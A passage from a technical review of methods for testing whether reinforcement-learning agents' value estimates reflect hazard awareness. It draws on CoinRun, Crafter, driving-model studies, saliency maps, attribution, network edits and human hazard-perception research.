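Agents may crash less when they train with a danger signal even if the signal doesn't detect danger. To test for this, Tetteh and Fleming trained agents on the hard roads with a reward bonus multiplied by the confidence weight. In some runs they fixed the weight at 0.85, and in others they copied it from a different episode, so that it varied realistically but was unrelated to the current picture.

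| Confidence weight | Training runs | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|
| No caption bonus | 10 | 28.1% |
| Calculated from the current picture | 10 | 19.2% |
| Fixed at 0.85 | 15 | 17.6% |
| Copied from another episode | 15 | 21.0% |

The constant did about as well as the real weight. The difference of 1.6 percentage points could easily be chance (p = 0.71), though this doesn't prove that the two are equally good. The constant also did better than no bonus (p = 0.036), but by less than the experiment could reliably detect, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

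This control probably leaves some of the information from the picture in place. In the September version of the method, the weight multiplies the match between the picture and the safe captions, and that match changes from one picture to the next. If the October runs used the same bonus, they show that the agents didn't need a changing confidence weight, but they don't show that the agents could do without the captions.

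The copied signal is also useful for testing a critic. Suppose an agent slows down whenever its value falls below a threshold, and this reduces deaths. The tester can run the agent again and make it slow down just as often, but at times copied from other episodes. If deaths fall by the same amount, the benefit came from slowing down and not from the timing of the falls in value.

### Four faults in the evaluation software

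Tetteh and Fleming also found four faults in their evaluation that could invalidate a comparison without producing an error message.

1. The test roads were training roads. MetaDrive, the traffic simulator, wrapped scenario numbers round after 10,000, so scenario 10,007 was identical to scenario 7. The June paper also numbered its test roads from 10,000, so the roads it treated as unfamiliar were probably in the training set.
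2. The simulator generated new traffic at every reset, so two runs of the same scenario differed at all 1,000 steps. A tester who compares two agents on the "same" road has to fix the traffic first.
3. Replays depended on the hardware. All five replays on the original type of machine matched the recordings exactly, but none of the seven on other types did. This also affects any test that restores saved states or repeats recorded actions.
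4. The logged reward included the caption bonus, which made up more than 99% of it in nine runs. Without the bonus, those agents earned about as much as agents trained without captions.

The researchers fixed the traffic, separated the bonus from the task reward and replayed episodes only on hardware that reproduced the recordings. They left the road numbering unchanged for all four groups of agents in the training experiment. The comparison between the groups is still fair, but the catastrophe rates may be lower than they would be on new roads.

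### Distance or motion

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, studied a signal closer to a value estimate. They trained a network on pairs of short clips, labelled only with which clip was safer, to assign higher numbers to safer states. The network still differs from an ordinary critic, which predicts the discounted reward of a particular policy. The training also constrains only the total of these numbers over a clip, so the values of single states are noisy.

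On all nine tasks the researchers examined, this value was two to four standard deviations lower just before a safety violation than long before one. That pattern alone doesn't rule out elapsed time or speed as the cause. For one task, in which a robot moves towards a goal among hazards on the floor, they also calculated the rank correlation between the value and the distance to the nearest hazard. This correlation is 1 if the value always rises with distance and 0 if the two are unrelated. They then recalculated the values of the same states with the robot's velocity set to zero.

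| Layout | Correlation with distance | With velocity set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The network may respond mostly to motion. If the robot tends to move differently near hazards, a value that depended only on its velocity would still correlate somewhat with distance from them, and setting the velocity to zero would remove that correlation.

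But danger also depends on motion. A robot standing half a metre from a hazard won't enter it unless the robot starts to move, while one heading towards it at speed may be unable to stop. A good danger signal should therefore depend less on distance when the robot is still. The network may also be unreliable for stationary robots if its training included few of them.

The remaining correlations suggest that velocity and position both affect the value, as Haroon and Fleming also conclude. With every velocity set to zero, the value still rises with distance, fairly clearly in the second layout, and differences in velocity can't explain that. Something about the robot's position must contribute, although it could be the scenery around the hazards rather than the hazards themselves.

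A tester can separate the effect of speed from the effect of approaching the hazard by comparing recorded moments at the same distance and speed, one with the robot moving towards the hazard and one with it moving away. The value should be lower when the robot is approaching if it reflects the danger, but the same in both moments if it depends only on speed and distance. In CoinRun, the tester would compare a buzzsaw 20 steps ahead with one 20 steps behind. But the ground ahead would also differ, and recordings rarely contain two moments that differ only in the hazard, so the tester eventually has to edit the scene.

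## Changing the scene and the network to see what the value depends on

Editing the scene controls even for causes the tester hasn't thought to measure, which matching recorded moments can't do. The tester saves one moment of play, deletes the buzzsaw from a copy, and runs the critic on both versions. Speed, scenery and elapsed time are the same in both, so any difference in value is the dip caused by the buzzsaw.

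A critic without memory always gives the same output for the same picture, so this difference contains no random variation, and even the skilled agent's dip of 0.005 can be measured. But almost any change to the input shifts a network's output slightly, so the tester also needs to measure the effect of a harmless edit of similar size, such as swapping one background object for another. If harmless edits typically move the value by 0.004, a difference of 0.005 at one buzzsaw is weak evidence that the agent recognises the hazard.

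### Editing one hazard

Removing a buzzsaw from a scene the agent reached during play shows whether that blade lowered the value there. Adding one to an empty stretch lets the tester choose its distance from the agent, such as 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The tester can also make a blade harmless by moving it to a high ledge, like the lookalikes described earlier.

The tester should read the value with and without the buzzsaw before the game moves on. After a few steps the agent will have acted differently in the two versions, so its position will differ too. To compare longer stretches, the tester can replay the same actions in both. If the agent has memory, the tester also has to delete the buzzsaw from every earlier frame that showed it.

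Driving researchers use the same idea to find which road user matters most. *Potential Field as Scene Affordance for Behavior Change-Based Visual Risk Object Identification* (2024) describes a method for scenes where a model predicts that the car will stop. The method removes one road user at a time from the video, fills in the gap, and runs the model again. The road user whose removal changes the prediction most counts as the risk.

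### Ranking the edited scenes in advance

Naderi and colleagues used edits like these to test what a critic had learned about the game Crafter. Their agent receives the scene as a grid of symbols, so a tester can change a single tile or item and nothing else. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting a diamond. It also gains 0.1 for each unit of health it recovers and loses 0.1 for each unit it loses.

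Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Choose many states with some property, such as the agent facing a diamond.
2. Make several edited copies of each state.
3. Use the rules of the game to say in advance how the copies should rank by value.
4. Run the frozen critic on every copy.
5. Count a success only if the whole predicted ranking holds, and report the share of states that succeed.

They froze the agent after 10 billion steps of training and recorded 10,000 new episodes, more than 9.4 million steps in all. They drew the test states from these episodes.

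| What the critic should have learned | Predicted ranking | States | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe | Diamond with pickaxe is above the other three combinations | 3,483 | 95.6% |
| Collecting iron requires a stone pickaxe | Iron with pickaxe is above the other three combinations | 6,567 | 87.7% |
| Only a ripe plant is ready to eat | Ripe is above unripe | 1,883 | 99.3% |
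| Water matters most to a thirsty agent in poor health | Visible water adds the most value when health and drink are both low | 9,473 | 82.3% |
| Food matters most to a hungry agent in poor health | A visible cow adds the most value when health and food are both low | 9,692 | 83.2% |

A critic that ranked the copies at random would pass the plant test half the time and each of the other tests about a quarter of the time. All five rates are far above these chance levels, but they come from a single trained agent.

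In the diamond test, the four copies covered every combination of having or lacking a diamond and a pickaxe. If the critic had learned only that diamonds go with reward, the diamond should have raised the value even when the agent had no pickaxe and so couldn't collect it. Naderi and colleagues left out states where the agent had the materials to make a new pickaxe immediately. All the remaining states came from just before a successful collection, so the result covers only diamonds within reach.

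The predicted ranking has a loophole, however. A critic that added one bonus for a diamond and a separate bonus for a pickaxe would also put the pair on top, without having learned that one requires the other. A stricter test measures how much more the diamond is worth when the agent has the pickaxe:

$$\left[V(\text{diamond, pickaxe}) - V(\text{pickaxe only})\right] - \left[V(\text{diamond only}) - V(\text{neither})\right]$$

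For the critic with two separate bonuses, this is zero. Naderi and colleagues have some evidence against that explanation, because adding tools and materials generally lowered the value. The water and food tests are closer to the stricter form, because they compare how much visible water or food adds to the value under different conditions. When health was low, water added more for a thirsty agent than for one with a full drink level in 98.5% of states. It added more at low health than at full health in 85.6% of states, so the link with health was less reliable.

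### Lava as a way out

The same critic's value was high at the start of an episode, fell quickly as the agent completed achievements, and stayed near zero for most of the rest. Each achievement is rewarded only once, so little reward was left. The agent has no memory, and the critic seems to use the inventory to track progress. Naderi and colleagues took one moment 20% of the way through each episode and another 80% of the way through, and swapped their inventories. In 89.1% of episodes, the later inventory lowered the value in both scenes. A tester who found a low value late in an episode could easily attribute it to danger when the cause was a full inventory.

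The agent also ended 69.0% of its episodes by entering lava. The share was 78.0% in episodes where it had collected a diamond and 64.2% in the others. Lava ends the episode without any penalty, whereas an agent that stays alive may lose health, at a cost of 0.1 per unit. Regaining the health later doesn't fully make up for this, because later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, losing a unit now and regaining it 30 steps later is worth

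$$-0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.99^{30} \approx -0.026$$

In 99.2% of cases, the agent's food, water or energy was at 2 or below just before it entered lava, so it was probably about to lose health. When Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty of −2 for dying, it stopped ending its episodes in lava. It also got better at the two hardest tasks, collecting diamonds and eating plants.

Naderi and colleagues call states with negative values "depressed" and compare the agent to people who have lost their sense of meaning. None of their measurements bear on whether the agent has moods, and their data support a much simpler account, in which training favours whichever action brings more reward. The designers had made lava worth zero, and staying alive was sometimes worth less than that. The penalty experiment fits this account well, though it is only one training run.

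Even the simple account may not cover every case. The value was zero or higher in about 28% of the states just before lava, and many agents that entered lava still had a diamond to find. Some of these deaths may have been accidents. A tester could check the probability the policy gave to the fatal move. A high probability would mean training had favoured the move, and a low one would suggest an unlucky random choice.

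The negative values before lava are also poor evidence that the critic recognised the lava as a hazard. If the critic had predicted that the agent was certain to step into it, an accurate value would have been zero. A negative value reflects what the agent could expect if it stayed alive.

### The lava test nobody has run

The Crafter study didn't add, remove or move any lava, so it doesn't show how lava affects the value. A tester could use the same method to measure this. They would pick early states with plenty of reward left, at most one per episode, in which the agent stands next to solid rock. They would then edit the two rock tiles directly to one side of the agent.

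| Scene | Nearer tile | Farther tile |
|---|---|---|
| Lava beside the agent | Lava | Stone |
| Lava behind a wall | Stone | Lava |
| No lava | Stone | Stone |

If the critic recognises lava as a hazard, the value should be lowest with lava beside the agent and nearly the same in the other two scenes. The value might be slightly lower with lava behind the wall than with no lava, because the agent can dig through stone. The two scenes with lava contain the same tiles in a different order, so a critic that only counted lava tiles would give them about the same value.

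The lava behind the wall is also one tile farther away, which could explain a higher value. To check, the tester replaces the nearer stone with open ground, so the lava is still two tiles away but the agent can walk to it. The value should then be further below its no-lava level than it was with the wall in place.

As before, the tester can find out how far the value should fall by letting the agent play on from each scene many times. If the agent almost never steps into lava by accident, the value should fall only slightly, and the harmless edits become especially important.

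Late states are a more revealing test because lava should raise the unpenalised agent's value there, rather than lower it as in early states. Suppose staying alive is worth −0.05 and the agent steps into adjacent lava 80% of the time. Its value beside lava should then be 0.2 × −0.05, or −0.01, which is higher than without the lava. For the agent trained with a −2 penalty, lava should lower the value in both early and late states. If the critic had only learned to give low values to scenes with lava, lava would lower the unpenalised agent's value in late states too.

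### Edits that change too much

An edit can create a picture the agent would never meet in play, and the critic's output for such a picture may mean very little. For example, no level contains the grey patch left by painting over a buzzsaw. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, recommend changing the game's internal state instead and letting the game draw the new picture. They also warn about "fat-hand" edits, which accidentally change something else that matters. Deleting a buzzsaw from a narrow passage might open a shortcut to the coin, and the value would then rise because of the shortcut as well as the missing buzzsaw. Naderi and colleagues acknowledge a problem of this kind in their diamond test, where they replaced diamonds with stone, which the agent can also mine.

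Real video has no internal state to edit, so in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) erased important objects from images of driving scenes. Five people rated the results of three removal tools on a five-point scale. The best-rated tool averaged 4.61, compared with 3.65 and 3.40 for the others, probably because it also removed shadows, reflections and glare. Manalu and colleagues still had to discard some edits, such as those where a car was gone but the red glare of its tail lights remained.

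Three driving models then processed the edited scenes. Each model writes a reason for its next manoeuvre and plans a path. The new reasons never mentioned the missing object, but the new path didn't always match the new reason. In one example, the reason changed from moving right to moving left, while the path hardly changed. A critic's value estimates and an actor's actions could fail to match in the same way.

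In *ExceptionDrive*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead added hazards to real driving scenes. They tested seven systems that plan a car's path on 3,181 pairs of original and edited scenes. Every system's path entered the hazard area in more than 78% of the edited scenes. The system whose path changed most after the edit still entered it in 78.9%. A large change in output therefore shows that a system is sensitive to an edit, but not that it responds correctly. Testers should also check that a critic's value moves in the predicted direction and by about the right amount.

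Another way to avoid impossible pictures is to average over real ones. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) divides a value estimate among the features of a state. A feature's Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added. *ReShap* (2026) applies Shapley values to an agent's choice of action. To leave a feature out, it averages over the states the agent is likely to visit, given the remaining features.

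This keeps the scenes realistic, but it can divide the credit wrongly when features occur together. Suppose buzzsaws nearly always stand on metal floors. If the tester hides the buzzsaw and keeps the floor, most of the matching states still contain a buzzsaw, so the average value hardly changes. The floor then gets some of the credit even if the critic ignores floors. To find out whether the buzzsaw itself lowers the value, it's better to delete it from the game.

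### What saliency maps leave open

A saliency map is a heat map of the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output. One common method blurs a small patch, measures how much the output changes, and repeats this across the picture. If the map highlights a buzzsaw, that part of the picture affects the output, but the agent may not have recognised the buzzsaw as a danger.

Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps, and found that only three of the claims had further experimental support. They then tested some typical explanations by editing two Atari games.

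In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and agents often open a tunnel through the wall. A saliency map highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at it. When Atrey and colleagues moved the whole pattern of bricks sideways, the highlighting didn't reliably move with the tunnel. It weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right, so it depended heavily on their location.

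Their experiment with Amidar, a maze game with enemies, is closer to a hazard test. In the saliency maps, enemies near the player appeared more salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby threats. But over 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency was weak and changed sign from one enemy to another. Moving the enemies closer or farther away had almost no effect on their saliency. The agent may still have responded to nearby enemies, but the maps weren't evidence that it did.

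Saliency maps can still suggest ideas worth testing. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a network to predict the reward in a small grid game, where an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal square. Saliency maps led them to suspect that the network predicted a reward whenever no goal was visible, because the agent covers the goal when it arrives. When they removed the goal, the network predicted a reward of about 1, although the correct answer was 0.

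Agents trained on this faulty reward did almost as well as agents trained on the real one, even in a version of the game with two goals. An edit can therefore expose a real error that has little effect on behaviour. The network predicted immediate rather than future reward, but the same caution applies to a critic.

### Tracing the value through the network

A tester can edit the scene to find out whether the value depends on a buzzsaw, and look inside the network to find out how. In 2020, researchers used a technique called attribution to examine the network of a CoinRun agent that failed about one level in 200.

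Choose a hidden layer, and let $a_i$ be the activity of its $i$th unit for a particular picture. The rest of the network, F, turns these activities into the value. The researchers raised all the activities together from zero to their actual levels and added up how much each one changed the value along the way:

$$\text{attribution}_i = a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(\alpha a)\, d\alpha$$

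The attributions add up to the value minus F(0), the output when all activities in the layer are zero. Suppose the value is 0.80 plus 0.05 for each unit of activity in a coin detector, minus 0.10 for each unit in a buzzsaw detector. If the activities are 1 and 2, the coin contributes +0.05 and the buzzsaw −0.20, so the value is 0.65. In real networks, the slopes change as the activities rise, so the formula uses an integral.

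In the third of five image-processing layers, the researchers grouped units that tended to contribute together. Some groups clearly corresponded to objects, such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left. Because the layer preserves position, they could also see which part of the picture was raising or lowering the value.

This revealed a false alarm in which the value dropped from 94% to 85% for a single step. The buzzsaw detector was responding to the agent's own character, which was grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background. Attribution traced most of the effect to the character. A real buzzsaw was also visible, so anyone looking only at the value trace could have scored the drop as a correct response. The drop was too brief to affect what the agent did.

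Attribution can also mislead, particularly on unusual pictures. For this one, most of the detectors had both large positive and large negative contributions, and the researchers had no good explanation. Even on ordinary pictures, the buzzsaw detector sometimes raised the value in one spot and lowered it in the spot beside it. The researchers suspected that when objects often appear together, the network has many equivalent ways to divide the credit among them. The game also has a beige character, so a tester could check their account of the false alarm by redrawing the picture with that character and seeing whether the value returned to about 94%.

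### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

The researchers then tested their reading of the network by changing its weights. If $v$ is the direction of activity that signals a buzzsaw, they multiplied the incoming activity by

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{T}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

before the next layer used it. This removes whatever part of the activity lies along $v$ and leaves the rest alone, so later layers no longer receive that signal. They tested each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused each failure.

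| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw signal removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Signal for left-moving enemies removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw signal made the agent fail at buzzsaws about 34 times as often but hardly changed its other failures. This is strong evidence that the agent used the signal to avoid buzzsaws in particular. If removing it had damaged the network generally, the agent should have died more often at enemies too.

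The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent failed because of them in 32.20% of levels. The edit therefore produced only about 39% of the extra failures that complete blindness would cause. Repeating the edit raised this to around 50% at most before other abilities suffered, so the network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws.

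Backup detectors like these can make an edit look as if it had no effect. Suppose the value falls by 0.14 at a buzzsaw whenever either of two detectors responds. Removing one detector leaves the fall at 0.14, so a tester might conclude that the value doesn't depend on that detector. The fall disappears only if the tester removes both. Deleting the buzzsaw from the scene avoids this problem because it stops all the detectors from responding to it at once. It therefore makes sense to edit the scene first, then measure how much of the effect each detector accounts for.

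The table covers only behaviour. The researchers counted failures but didn't report how far the value fell at buzzsaws after the edit. A tester could measure this by running two copies of the network, with the original playing the game and the edited copy calculating values for the same pictures. If the fall is smaller in the edited copy at buzzsaws but not at lava, the value depends on the buzzsaw signal. If the edited copy played, it would soon reach different places, which would make the values harder to compare.

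### More recent network edits

Later work has used similar edits to study planning in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that changing a Sokoban agent's internal plan made it form and carry out worse plans. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that such an agent stores its planned route in 59 of its channels, which are grids of activity laid over the board. When they erased what these channels carried over from earlier steps, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, they also tested 37 randomly chosen route channels, which reduced it by 41.3%.

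Taufeeque and colleagues found that the simple classifiers earlier studies had trained to read the agent's plan also picked up channels that merely correlated with it. Using those classifiers to change the agent's next move worked less often than changing the route channels directly. Similarly, even if a classifier can detect a buzzsaw ahead from a network's activity, the value may not depend on that activity.

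They also think the critic probably works by counting the squares on the planned route, since every step in Sokoban reduces the reward by 0.1. If so, even a harmless obstacle would lower the value if it forced a detour. A hazard test on such an agent would need a comparison scene where a harmless obstacle forces an equally long detour.

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for similar signals in language models. They trained a small network to predict, from a model's internal activity, whether the model would answer a question correctly, and called the units this network relied on most "value neurons". Silencing the top 1% of these units in one layer cut a model's accuracy on maths problems from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Silencing the same number of random units left accuracy between 73.4% and 77.0%.

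It's less clear that these units represent value. Silencing any component the model needs for reasoning would lower its accuracy, whether or not that component predicts success. In the layer Xu and colleagues tested, the edit barely affected recall of facts, so the damage wasn't general. But they describe their evidence as preliminary, partly because these units may overlap with the most active ones. The CoinRun edit was more specific, because it made the agent fail at one kind of object without affecting how it handled the others.

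Some recent work on robots has found promising internal signals of failure but has not yet edited them. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) recorded 500 attempts by a robot model at household tasks and split its internal activity into 2,048 features. They could distinguish failures from successes with an AUC of 0.71, using only activity from before recovery became impossible. At their strictest alarm setting, they caught 33% of failures in time and raised false alarms on 14% of successes.

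Of the 30 attempts in which one feature was most active, 29 failed, and the robot was usually standing almost still beside the object it was meant to move. The feature might help cause the robot to stall, or it might only respond once the robot has stalled. Silencing the feature during new attempts and checking whether the robot still stalled as often would help to show which explanation is right.

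## Judging whether a low value shows awareness

Suppose a critic passes all the tests so far. Its value estimate falls at buzzsaws on new levels, stays steady when the tester deletes them, and falls while the agent can still jump clear. The agent then recognises buzzsaws as hazards. To call the agent aware of a buzzsaw, the tester also needs evidence that it can use information about the buzzsaw to predict events and choose actions.

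A fall in an agent's value estimate is weak evidence that it is aware of a hazard, because the estimate predicts only total future reward. A critic can learn that a sight predicts a low total without learning how it leads to harm.

### What "aware" can mean

If someone says a driver was aware of a cyclist, they could mean that the driver detected the cyclist, judged them to be a danger, predicted that they would pull out, or braked in response. Psychologists often separate some of these with Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which describes how people keep track of a changing scene. Ventsislavova, in *Evaluating Hazard Perception and Prediction Across Different Countries*, sets out its three levels:

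1. Perception is noticing what is in the scene, such as a cyclist at the end of a side road.
2. Comprehension is working out what it means, for instance that the cyclist is looking the other way.
3. Projection is predicting what will happen next, which here is that the cyclist will pull out.

Ventsislavova says the theory of situation awareness doesn't explain well how drivers choose a response, so an agent's actions need a separate test. According to Crundall, researchers also disagree about whether situation awareness is the process of learning about a scene or the resulting knowledge. The theory's levels are still a useful checklist either way.

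To perceive a walking enemy in CoinRun, the agent needs the information that an enemy is, say, three tiles ahead. To comprehend it, the agent also needs the information that the enemy is deadly and walking left. To project, it would have to predict that the enemy will turn round and be out of the way by the time the character lands. A critic could give the scene a low value using only perception and comprehension.

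### Looking at a hazard isn't enough

Eye trackers let researchers time a driver's first look at a hazard separately from the response. In *The development of hazard perception*, Huestegge, Skottke and colleagues (2010) showed 90 still pictures of traffic to 20 inexperienced drivers (nine months of driving on average) and 20 experienced ones (five years). The drivers pressed a key if they would brake. The experienced drivers pressed it sooner but hadn't looked at the hazard reliably sooner, so their advantage came between the first look and the key press. Both groups pressed the key for about the same share of pictures, so the inexperienced drivers probably weren't just less willing to call something a hazard.

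In *Detection or Appraisal*, Malone and Brünken got a different result with animated scenes. Their 22 experienced drivers looked at more of the hazards, and sooner, than the 15 learners did. Once they had looked at a hazard, the experienced drivers were more likely than the learners to respond to it, but no faster. Malone and Brünken suggest that knowing where to look matters only when the scene is moving. That is plausible, but the two experiments used different scenes, so something else about the scenes could explain the difference. In both experiments, the less experienced drivers did worse even after they had looked at the hazard.

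Looking directly at a hazard doesn't guarantee that a driver detects it either. According to a common explanation that Robbins describes, the driver in some collisions, many of them with motorcycles, looks towards the approaching vehicle but forms no representation of it.

Detection and appraisal can also happen at different times in an agent. In the earlier example, the blade became identifiable at step 114 and the value fell at step 120. If a simple classifier could identify the blade from the network's activity at step 115, the network had detected it five steps before the value fell. The value may have fallen later because a distant blade has little effect on the agent's chance of finishing. The delay wouldn't mean the critic was slow, since it computes a new value from each picture.

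### Bodily signals before a hazard

A driver's body may react to a hazard before the driver presses anything. Sweating makes the skin conduct electricity better, and researchers treat brief rises in conductance as a sign of arousal. Such a rise is probably the closest human counterpart to a fall in an agent's value estimate, because it can indicate danger without showing what the danger is.

University of Strathclyde researchers measured these responses in *Understanding how drivers learn to anticipate risk on the road* (2013). Experienced drivers were twice as likely as novices, and three times as likely as learners, to show one as a hazard developed. Novices who had driven less than 1,000 miles responded much like learners, while those who had driven further responded almost like experienced drivers. Kinnear (2009), in *Driving as You Feel*, links this learning curve to Damasio's somatic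 marker hypothesis, which proposes that feelings bias people's judgements and decisions. On this account, the signal resembles a critic's value because both sum up past outcomes.

But these responses may not be specific to hazards. Researchers in the United States repeated the experiment with 38 young drivers and added clips of routine driving. Licensed drivers responded to 35% of the hazard clips and learners to 24%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Across both groups, people responded to 29% of the hazard clips and 24% of the routine ones, which isn't a reliable difference either. The researchers suspect they found no reliable differences because the hazards in their clips had little time to build up. Still, without the routine clips, every response to a hazard clip would have looked like anticipation.

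People may also perform skilfully without anticipating hazards. Tagliabue et al. (2019) trained people on a moped simulator. Those who trained actively performed better, and this improvement carried over to new scenes, but the anticipation they had shown on repeated courses didn't seem to.

Psychologists have argued for years about whether signals like these can come before conscious knowledge. Much of the argument concerns the Iowa gambling task, in which players choose cards from four decks. Two decks pay large wins but lose money overall, and the other two pay smaller wins but make a profit. In 1997, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues reported that healthy players began to avoid the bad decks, and showed skin responses when about to choose from them, before they could say which decks were bad. In 2004, Maia and McClelland questioned players in more detail and found that those who were choosing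 well could nearly always report enough about the decks to justify their choices.

A signal can seem to come before knowledge because the questions used to test that knowledge were too crude. The same could happen when testing an agent. If the value estimate falls because of a buzzsaw, some information about the buzzsaw must have reached the critic. If a tester can't find the blade's position in the network, their method may have been too weak.

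### Why a black screen works better than a frozen picture

The hazard prediction test measures drivers' knowledge more directly, because drivers have to say what happens next. In *What happens next?* (2009), researchers stopped clips just before a hazard and blacked out the screen or left the last picture showing. Experienced drivers predicted more hazards than novices only when the screen went black. Novices did significantly better when the picture stayed up. Raftery and Wundersitz explain that pausing alerts viewers that something is about to happen and gives them time to search the picture for clues. After a blackout, viewers can use only what they had already noticed and understood.

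A blackout can also be a hint that a hazard is coming, so people may start to treat anything suspicious as a hazard. Crundall therefore included clips where no hazard followed.

The cut-off point also affects scores. Crundall made three versions of 30 clips and showed them to 42 drivers. Drivers scored 88.1% when the clips stopped immediately before the hazard, for example just before a pedestrian stepped into the road. They scored 79.1% when the clips stopped about 0.8 seconds earlier, and 56.9% when they stopped about 1.25 seconds earlier, when the pedestrian's head had only just come into view. Experienced drivers scored 79.9% overall and novices 69.5%, and the gap between them didn't reliably depend on the cut-off. Raftery and Wundersitz warn that stopping before any useful clue appears leaves drivers nothing to predict from, while stopping after the hazard has become obvious makes the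 test so easy that it can't separate the groups.

Crundall also asked drivers to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The experienced drivers in this experiment made more accurate predictions but weren't reliably more confident. In another experiment, people were less confident about hazards that emerged from behind something than about hazards they expected in clips where nothing happened. A single confidence rating was therefore a poor substitute for asking drivers what they expected.

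The prediction test doesn't measure how people judge danger or decide what to do. A Spanish version adds the question "What would you do in this situation?"

### A blackout test for agents

A tester can't ask a CoinRun agent what happens next, but they can look for the answer in its network. The test might work like this:

1. The tester freezes the network and lets the agent play new levels, saving the game at several points in each hazard window.
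2. At each point, they cut off the pictures and keep the network's activity from the last one.
3. They run the game on from the saved state to find out what the hazard does next, and where and when it would hit the character.
4. They train a probe, which is a simple classifier, to read these answers from the activity. They train it on one set of levels and test it on another.
5. They alter the activity that the probe relies on and check whether the agent's actions change to match.

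It's better to use the probe to predict where an enemy will be in ten steps, or what the character would hit if it kept running, than whether the agent will die. A skilled agent rarely dies, so a prediction of death would have the same weakness as the value.

Buzzsaws don't move, so enemies are better for testing projection, especially enemies that are about to turn round. Suppose the probe correctly places 85% of the enemies that keep walking but only 20% of those that turn. The network then has information about enemies' positions and directions, but there is no sign that it predicts the turns.

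The probe might be making the prediction instead of the agent, by inferring it from details of the picture, whereas in the driver's test the driver makes the prediction. To guard against this, the tester can keep the probe simple and train an identical one on an untrained copy of the agent's network. If both probes do equally well, the agent didn't learn to make the prediction during training.

The tester can also move the cut-off through the hazard window and plot the probe's accuracy at each step. Before the first usable cue, the probe should do no better than guessing. If it does better, it is probably using the scenery.

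Comparing a black screen with a frozen picture doesn't work for an agent without memory, because its activity depends only on the current picture, not on how long that picture has been shown or what came before it. If the agent has memory, the tester can keep showing it black pictures and measure how long it retains information about the hazard. However, the agent has probably never seen a black picture, so a poor result could simply mean that the picture confused it.

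The closest existing work is on Sokoban. In the 2025 studies described earlier, agents had learned to store plans for their coming moves, and altering those plans changed what the agents did. An agent trained on reward can therefore hold and use information about the future. But the plans were for the agent's own moves, in a puzzle without hazards. Rogers and colleagues looked for signs of coming failure in a robot model's activity, but they predicted whether an attempt would fail, which is closer to a value estimate than to an account of what happens next.

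### The buzzsaw behind the enemy

One of the CoinRun agent's deaths shows how briefly information about a hazard can last. While the agent was in mid-air, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw from view. The agent moved too far to the right and could not avoid the buzzsaw when it reappeared.

If the enemy covered the buzzsaw completely, the agent had no information about it while it was hidden, because the network has no memory. We can tell without an experiment that deleting the hidden buzzsaw would not have changed the network's activity, value or action probabilities. The value may still have been low, since enemies are deadly too, but the buzzsaw can't have been the reason. The agent may well have recognised the buzzsaw a moment earlier, before the enemy covered it.

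People can remember a hidden hazard, but they also find such hazards harder to respond to. *Effects of hazard types on drivers’ risk rating and hazard response* (Sun and Hua, 2019) describes a study in which 75 drivers watched clips of 24 hazards, half of them covert, meaning hidden for part of the time. Drivers responded to fewer of the covert hazards and took longer to do so. But when they watched the clips again, they rated the covert hazards as riskier than the overt ones. Slow responses therefore don't mean that drivers considered these hazards minor, although we can't tell from ratings made during a replay what the drivers knew the first time.

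An enemy that hides a hazard provides a natural blackout test for an agent with memory. The tester prepares two runs that end in the same picture of an enemy, but in one of them the enemy is covering a buzzsaw that the agent saw earlier. If everything else in the two runs is the same, any difference in the network's activity must come from its memory of the buzzsaw. If the agent also steers differently, it is using that memory.

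Another of the CoinRun agent's deaths looks more like a failure to choose the right action. The agent pressed down to delay a jump, which made it step off a box and onto an enemy. The agent may have had all the information it needed about the enemy.

### Whose awareness it would be

An agent can use information about a hazard to avoid it only if that information reaches the actor. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) compared agents whose actor and critic share most of a network with agents that have a separate network for each. They trained both kinds of agent on Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes a version of CoinRun. They then estimated the mutual information between each network's activity and various facts about the game, which is how much can be learned about one from the other.

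The table shows how these estimates changed, for one standard training algorithm, when the actor and critic had separate networks.

| What the activity reveals | Actor's network | Critic's network |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is on | −20% | +35% |
| How much reward is still to come | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two successive moments | +23% | −48% |
| Whether one moment directly follows another | −96% | +324% |

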